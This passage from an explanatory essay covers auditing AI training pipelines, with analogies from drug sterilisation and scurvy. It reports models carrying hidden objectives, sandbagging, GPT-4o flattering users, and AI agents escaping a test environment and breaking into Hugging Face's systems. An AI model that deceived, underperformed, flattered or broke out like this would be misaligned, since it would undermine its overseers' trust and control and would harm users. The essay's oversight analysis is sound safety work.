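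Three successes are too few to show that an audit with full access works reliably. If such an audit had only a 37% chance of succeeding, three teams would still all succeed about one time in twenty. The teams also examined the same model, so their success is weak evidence that audits would find other objectives. Access to the training data may have particularly helped them, because the invented documents described the flaws in plain English. The lists of numbers in the owl experiment would have given them no such clue.

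Auditors did worse in a later exercise. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately scored below their real ability in certain tests, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones. Training a suspect model on a correct example restored its full performance, but it sometimes also raised the scores of models that had not been underperforming, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had scored low deliberately.

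### What a planted objective measures

Planting an objective in a model gives the audit a known right answer, as planted faults do for tests of graders. With enough models, a developer can measure the audit's sensitivity. For example, auditors might examine 40 models without knowing which 20 have a planted objective. If they identify 16 of the planted objectives and wrongly flag one of the 20 clean models, the audit has a sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The clean models are essential because auditors who flagged every model would otherwise seem perfect.

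Auditors can use these two rates to combine the audit result with other evidence. If a new model had a 20% chance of having a hidden objective before the audit, a clean result lowers that chance to 5%. But if the same audit catches only 30% of objectives that arise naturally, the chance falls to about 16%.

A natural defect may well be harder to find than a planted one. The makers of a planted objective have to think of it first, so people can describe it, and auditors with similar backgrounds are likely to think of it too. The makers also train the model until their tests confirm that it has the objective. A natural defect may be weak or appear only in rare situations, and nobody has checked that it is there. Auditors in an exercise also know that a planted objective is likely, so they search longer than they might with an ordinary model before release.

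Natural defects can also be easier to find than planted ones. A maker can train a model to deny its objective, while a natural defect may be apparent to anyone who asks, as OpenAI's goblins were. So a sensitivity measured on planted objectives can be too high or too low for natural ones, and a team has no good reason to assume that it applies unchanged.

Developers could narrow the gap by keeping old models whose natural defects are now known. For example, they could give a new team of auditors an early version of Claude Opus 4 that obeyed harmful system prompts, without saying what was wrong with it. The collection would still leave out any defect that nobody has found.

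## Controlling the process when the product cannot be tested

Audits of finished models can miss defects, so developers also have to control how they make a model. Manufacturers of sterile medicines have worked this way for decades. Testing a vial for microbes ruins it, because the tester has to open it and try to grow them from the contents. BioPharm International's *Addressing Limitations of Sterility Testing* points out that testing a whole batch would leave nothing to release.

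Testing a few vials will usually miss rare contamination. If 1% of a batch is contaminated, a test of 20 vials has an 18% chance of detecting it, according to a table in Prince's *USP Sterility Test*. If 0.1% is contaminated, the chance is 2%. For products sterilised by heat, the usual target is at most one contaminated unit in a million. By the rule of three, a maker would have to test about 3 million vials and find them all clean to show by sampling that it had met this target.

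Makers can meet the target anyway because heat kills microbes at a predictable rate. If a vial starts with *N*₀ spores, and each *D* minutes of heating kills 90% of those still alive, the average number left after *t* minutes is

*N* = *N*₀ × 10^(−*t*/*D*)

If a vial starts with a million spores and *D* is 1 minute, an average of one spore survives after 6 minutes. After 12 minutes, about one vial in a million still contains a live spore. To test the steriliser, the maker puts packets of heat-resistant spores in the places hardest to heat, runs the cycle and checks whether any survive. After that, the maker can use records of time and temperature to check that each load got the same treatment.

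### Validating a process

*Process validation* means showing with evidence that a process reliably gives its product the required properties. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *Guideline on General Principles of Process Validation* (1987) explains that manufacturers need it because "quality cannot be inspected or tested into the finished product". For medicines, the FDA replaced this guideline with *Process Validation* (2011), which keeps the principle and applies it to a product's whole life. The manufacturer designs the process, shows that it works at commercial scale, and then keeps collecting data to detect any drift in the process.

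The Global Harmonization Task Force's *Quality Management Systems* (2004), guidance from a group of medical device regulators and companies, allows manufacturers to check a process's output instead of validating the process if checking is possible, safe enough on its own, and affordable. Otherwise, they should validate the process or redesign it until a simple check is enough. Sterilisation and package sealing need validation, for example, while checking the output is usually enough for wiring harnesses.

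ISO 9001, a widely used quality management standard, has a similar rule. It requires validating processes "where the resulting output cannot be verified by subsequent monitoring or measurement" (quoted in Hammar, 2017). Hammar's example is a weld whose strength nobody can test without breaking it. A new edition replaced the 2015 text in 2026 but probably keeps this rule, since ANSI's *ISO 9001:2026* describes the changes as mainly editorial and Perry Johnson Registrars' *ISO 9001:2026* does not list the clause among those changed in the final draft.

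An AI team can ask the regulators' two questions about every row of its assumption inventory. The team should use a program to check the answers to arithmetic problems, but it has to control how it collects 100,000 preference labels, because nobody can check whether they reflect what people really value.

The regulators' guidance divides validation into three phases, which translate fairly well to a training pipeline:

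1. *Installation.* The maker confirms that the equipment is set up correctly. An AI team would confirm that the program loaded the planned files and the right version of each grader.
2. *Operation.* The maker runs the process at the limits of what it allows. An AI team would try the longest episodes, badly formatted answers and planted faults.
3. *Performance.* The maker shows that the process gives good results repeatedly under normal conditions.

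The third phase is easy to get wrong. Hammar warns that a process may work well for a single trial order and then fail at 100 orders a day. Similarly, a labelling process that worked for a week with the five best annotators may not work for six months with 200 new ones.

The analogy has a serious weakness, because no formula like the one for heat converts hours of annotator training into a rate of wrong labels. AI developers are closer to the makers of medicines that heat would spoil. To test the production line, these makers run it as usual but fill the vials with a nutrient broth instead of the drug, then wait at least two weeks to see whether anything grows. In a run of more than 10,000 vials, one contaminated vial calls for an investigation, and two require the maker to validate the line again.

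An AI team could copy this by sending items with known answers through its whole labelling or grading pipeline, without telling the people who work on it. Even 10,000 correct results would show only that the error rate is probably below about 0.03%, and only for the kinds of error the items could reveal. That bound is much weaker than a steriliser's one in a million, but the test includes the handovers between teams.

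### When a process protects the wrong property

A manufacturer can follow a process perfectly and still make a dangerous product. The FDA's 1987 guideline describes heart valves that met every specification for material and size but broke inside patients. Machining had left microscopic scratches on the valves' support wires, and the metal cracked from fatigue. No specification covered scratches, so nobody checked for them.

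The history of scurvy shows how long such a gap can last. From 1795 the Royal Navy gave sailors on long voyages a daily ration of citrus juice, which prevented the disease. Nobody knew about vitamin C, and many doctors thought the acid prevented scurvy. The naval physician Thomas Trotter announced in *Dr. Trotter, on Citric Acid* (1800) that crystals of citric acid had cured scurvy as well as fresh fruit did. The crystals were cheaper than juice and lasted longer. But pure citric acid doesn't contain vitamin C, so Trotter's patients probably recovered because of something else they ate.

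Lemons cure scurvy because of their vitamin C, not their acid. In the 19th century the navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with limes from the West Indies, whose preserved juice contained very little vitamin C. An inspector could have tested the acidity of every barrel and approved them all. Steamships had also shortened voyages, so sailors often got home to fresh food before they fell ill, and the juice's weakness seldom showed. In 1900, *The Lime-Juice Ration* still called it "an article of medical faith" that antiscorbutics, above all the daily dose of lime juice, had nearly eliminated scurvy at sea.

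In 1907 the Norwegian researchers Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich found that guinea pigs fed on grain develop a disease like scurvy. Researchers could now compare foods by feeding them to the animals, and by 1918 a British team had found that fresh lime juice was only about a quarter as protective as fresh lemon juice. The navy needed a test that measured protection against scurvy, because better record-keeping would not have exposed the difference.

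AI developers could make the same mistake. A team might remove every mention of owls from its training data, but Cloud and colleagues showed that a preference for owls can still pass through lists of numbers. Users may also have reported no failures only because they have not yet put the model in a situation where the defect matters. Process controls are therefore no reason to stop looking for better tests.

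### Designing the fault out

The strongest controls are generally those that don't depend on somebody noticing a problem, and the best option is to make the fault impossible. At Anthropic and OpenAI, graders read the model's chain of thought by mistake. A pipeline can prevent this if one program runs the model's attempts and stores the reasoning separately, and the grading program has no permission to open that store. If the author of an environment then tries to use the reasoning by mistake, the grading program stops with an error.

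The grader might still see the model's reasoning if the model repeats it in its answer, in a code comment or in a file that the grader reads. An author in a hurry might also write a grader that bypasses the shared program, so the training program should accept rewards only from the shared program.

Even a perfect barrier between graders and a model's reasoning could protect less than its designers hoped. Redwood Research notes that rewarding a model's outputs can change its reasoning too, and that new models can inherit uninformative reasoning by training on the outputs of older ones. Its reviewer warns activists and company staff not to focus too much on the barrier, because the reasoning might become unreliable anyway. The barrier still seems worth building, since it takes little effort and removes one cause completely. Most defects don't have such a neat solution, though. For example,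 nobody can design a pipeline that rules out wrong labels.

### Scanning every run

If a team can't rule out a fault, it can have a program check every run for it, as OpenAI did when it built a scan for exposed reasoning. Checking every episode avoids the main weakness of sampling, because a fault in 0.01% of episodes is about as easy to find as one in 8%. Redwood Research's reviewer thinks it plausible that OpenAI's system will reliably solve the problem there.

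But a scan finds only what somebody has programmed it to find. The FDA's 1987 guideline describes a company that made a skin medicine with purified water. The purifier had an indicator that used the water's electrical conductivity to show when the purifier needed recharging. The company also used it to decide when to clean the purifier, but conductivity reveals dissolved salts, not bacteria. The medicine became contaminated with a disease-causing microbe, although the indicator had apparently worked as designed.

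A scan that crashes halfway through can also be mistaken for one that found nothing, because both report no faults. The scan should therefore report how many episodes it checked, and the team should compare that count with the number of episodes in the run. The team can also expose the reasoning on purpose in a few practice episodes and confirm that the alarm goes off.

OpenAI ran its new scan on past training runs, after the affected models had already learned from the graders' scores. Scanning during training would let a team stop the run after a few hundred bad episodes instead of discovering them months later.

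### Approving changes before they enter training

A *release gate* is a point that new data or environments can't pass until somebody approves them. The FDA's 1987 guideline recommends that manufacturers appoint people to review changes in products, processes, equipment and staff, and to decide whether a change requires validating the process again.

Changes that look harmless are the main danger. In one of the guideline's examples, a company replaces the machine that mixes a tablet's ingredients, assumes the new one works like the old one, and keeps the same mixing times. If the machines differ, some tablets could contain much more of the drug than others. The guideline also advises makers to look for subtle differences when they change raw material suppliers. An AI team makes similar changes when it hires a new annotation company or upgrades the model it uses as a judge.

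A training program can enforce the gate by refusing to load any file whose hash is not on the approved list. Any later edit changes the hash, so the edited file needs a new approval. Without this check, people can approve one version of an environment and train on another.

Gates are weaker than scans because they depend on what the reviewers look for. Anthropic's review of its environments, for example, checked for other faults and missed the exposed reasoning. Reviewers also run out of time. If authors submit 500 environments a month, a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each needs 83 hours, about half a working month, and ten minutes is not long to read a grader. A team can test its gate by submitting a few environments with planted faults and counting how many the reviewers approve.

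### Keeping records and naming owners

A team needs records to trace a fault it discovers later, though records alone don't prevent faults. Provenance records show where each dataset came from and which models trained on it, and change records show who altered what and when. OpenAI could scan its past runs only because it still had a record of what the graders had received.

The FDA recommends recording measurements as well as whether a test passed. Suppose a team requires its grader to agree with a trusted one at least 90% of the time, and the monthly figures are 97%, 95%, 93% and 91%. The team can see from these figures that the grader will probably fail next month, which it couldn't see from a list of four passes.

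Records go wrong when they describe what people intended instead of what the program did. The program should therefore write the record itself, and somebody has to compare it with the plan.

That job belongs to the owner named in the assumption inventory, who should be able to say when they last checked the assumption, what they found, and what would make them check it again. Ownership is a fairly weak control because it produces no evidence of its own, but scans break and approved lists go out of date if nobody is responsible for them. Ownership fails if the owner changes jobs and nobody takes over, or if the owner has no power to stop a training run. Owners may also hesitate to report a problem that would delay their own team's release, which is a good reason to have someone else repeat some of their checks.

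### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI had many of these controls in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. It flattered them, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

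OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through. The company had tested it in several ways:

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated evaluations of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
| A specific evaluation of sycophancy | None existed in the release process |

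OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers there were studying related problems, but this work was not part of the release process. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. The expert testers did not name sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' vague unease and the good numbers, and it released the update because the trial users liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

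The trial's good result was very weak evidence against sycophancy, because people often like flattery and users may prefer a sycophantic model to an honest one. The company should not have let that result outweigh the experts' warning.

Part of the cause seems to have been a similar flaw in training. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company evaluated the combined model but did not test it for sycophancy. OpenAI wrote this assessment a week after the release and did not publish an experiment that separated the causes.

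The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began returning to the earlier version, which took about a day.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases based on indirect measurements or human judgement, even when user trials look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even small updates and their known limitations.

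Giving testers' impressions more weight is sensible, but the case is easier to judge in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. Suppose one update in ten has a serious flaw, and testers express unease about 60% of the flawed updates and 20% of the sound ones. Out of every 100 updates, they would then warn about 6 flawed ones and 18 sound ones, so a warning would raise the chance of a flaw from 10% to 25%. That would justify a few more days of testing but probably not cancelling the update. A company could replace these invented numbers with real ones by recording its testers' warnings and how the updates turned out.

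### Outside review

Outside reviewers are less likely to share a company's blind spots, and they don't need its next release to succeed. But they usually arrive late and see little, so outside review is the weakest of these controls against a defect that nobody suspects.

What outsiders can find depends on what they receive:

| What the auditor receives | What the auditor can establish | What remains open |
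|---|---|---|
| The model's replies | Average differences between groups of people, and some leaked test questions | Rare triggers and hidden objectives |
| The model's internal activity | Some lies and some swapped answers | Kinds of deception the auditor's tools were not trained on |
| Training data and run records | Whether planned files were loaded and whether graders saw the reasoning | Properties that nobody thought to check |
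| The company's account of its own tests | Whether the conclusions follow from the evidence | Whether the company left evidence out |

Companies resist giving auditors more access because it could expose trade secrets and personal information. Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors could negotiate with companies, accepting less access to the model in return for more queries or computing power. Their experiments support this exchange for some audit tasks but not others, and they did not test the value of documentation and logs. Documentation and logs may matter more than the model itself for finding pipeline defects, since an auditor who could read a few hundred grader inputs could spot exposed reasoning in 8% of them without the model's weights.

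The same paper describes how little access outsiders can get even after a serious incident. After AI agents from OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They could examine only seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. An investigation on those terms is unlikely to find a problem that neither side had thought of.

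Redwood Research's review of the exposed reasoning had a more modest benefit. OpenAI shared a draft of its account before publication, but the draft left out crucial information, so the reviewer at first struggled to judge the key claims. OpenAI then added answers to the most important questions, which gave readers a better account than they would otherwise have had. The reviewer still had no access to the training data or the scale of the run.

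### Legal duties

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act comes close to requiring an assumption inventory. It applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The developer's data governance must address where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned it, and what the developer assumes it measures. The developer must also look for biases and gaps. The data must be relevant, representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete".

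The article doesn't set a maximum error rate or a method for measuring errors. A developer could satisfy much of it by carefully documenting data that nobody has sampled for errors, although an inspector could at least ask what supports each assumption.

The Act originally set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively, so a company should check which dates now apply to its system.

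California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report serious incidents but defines them narrowly. Goyal and colleagues explain that the definition covers death, injury and catastrophic risk caused by a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, so the break-in at Hugging Face did not trigger a mandatory report. A missing dataset or a grader that reads the model's reasoning would presumably not trigger one either.

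Goyal and colleagues also mention proposed federal legislation that would require audits of frontier AI companies. Without waiting for such a law, a company that wants an audit to find unmeasured defects could start by giving the auditor its assumption inventory, its run records and permission to ask about things not in the inventory.
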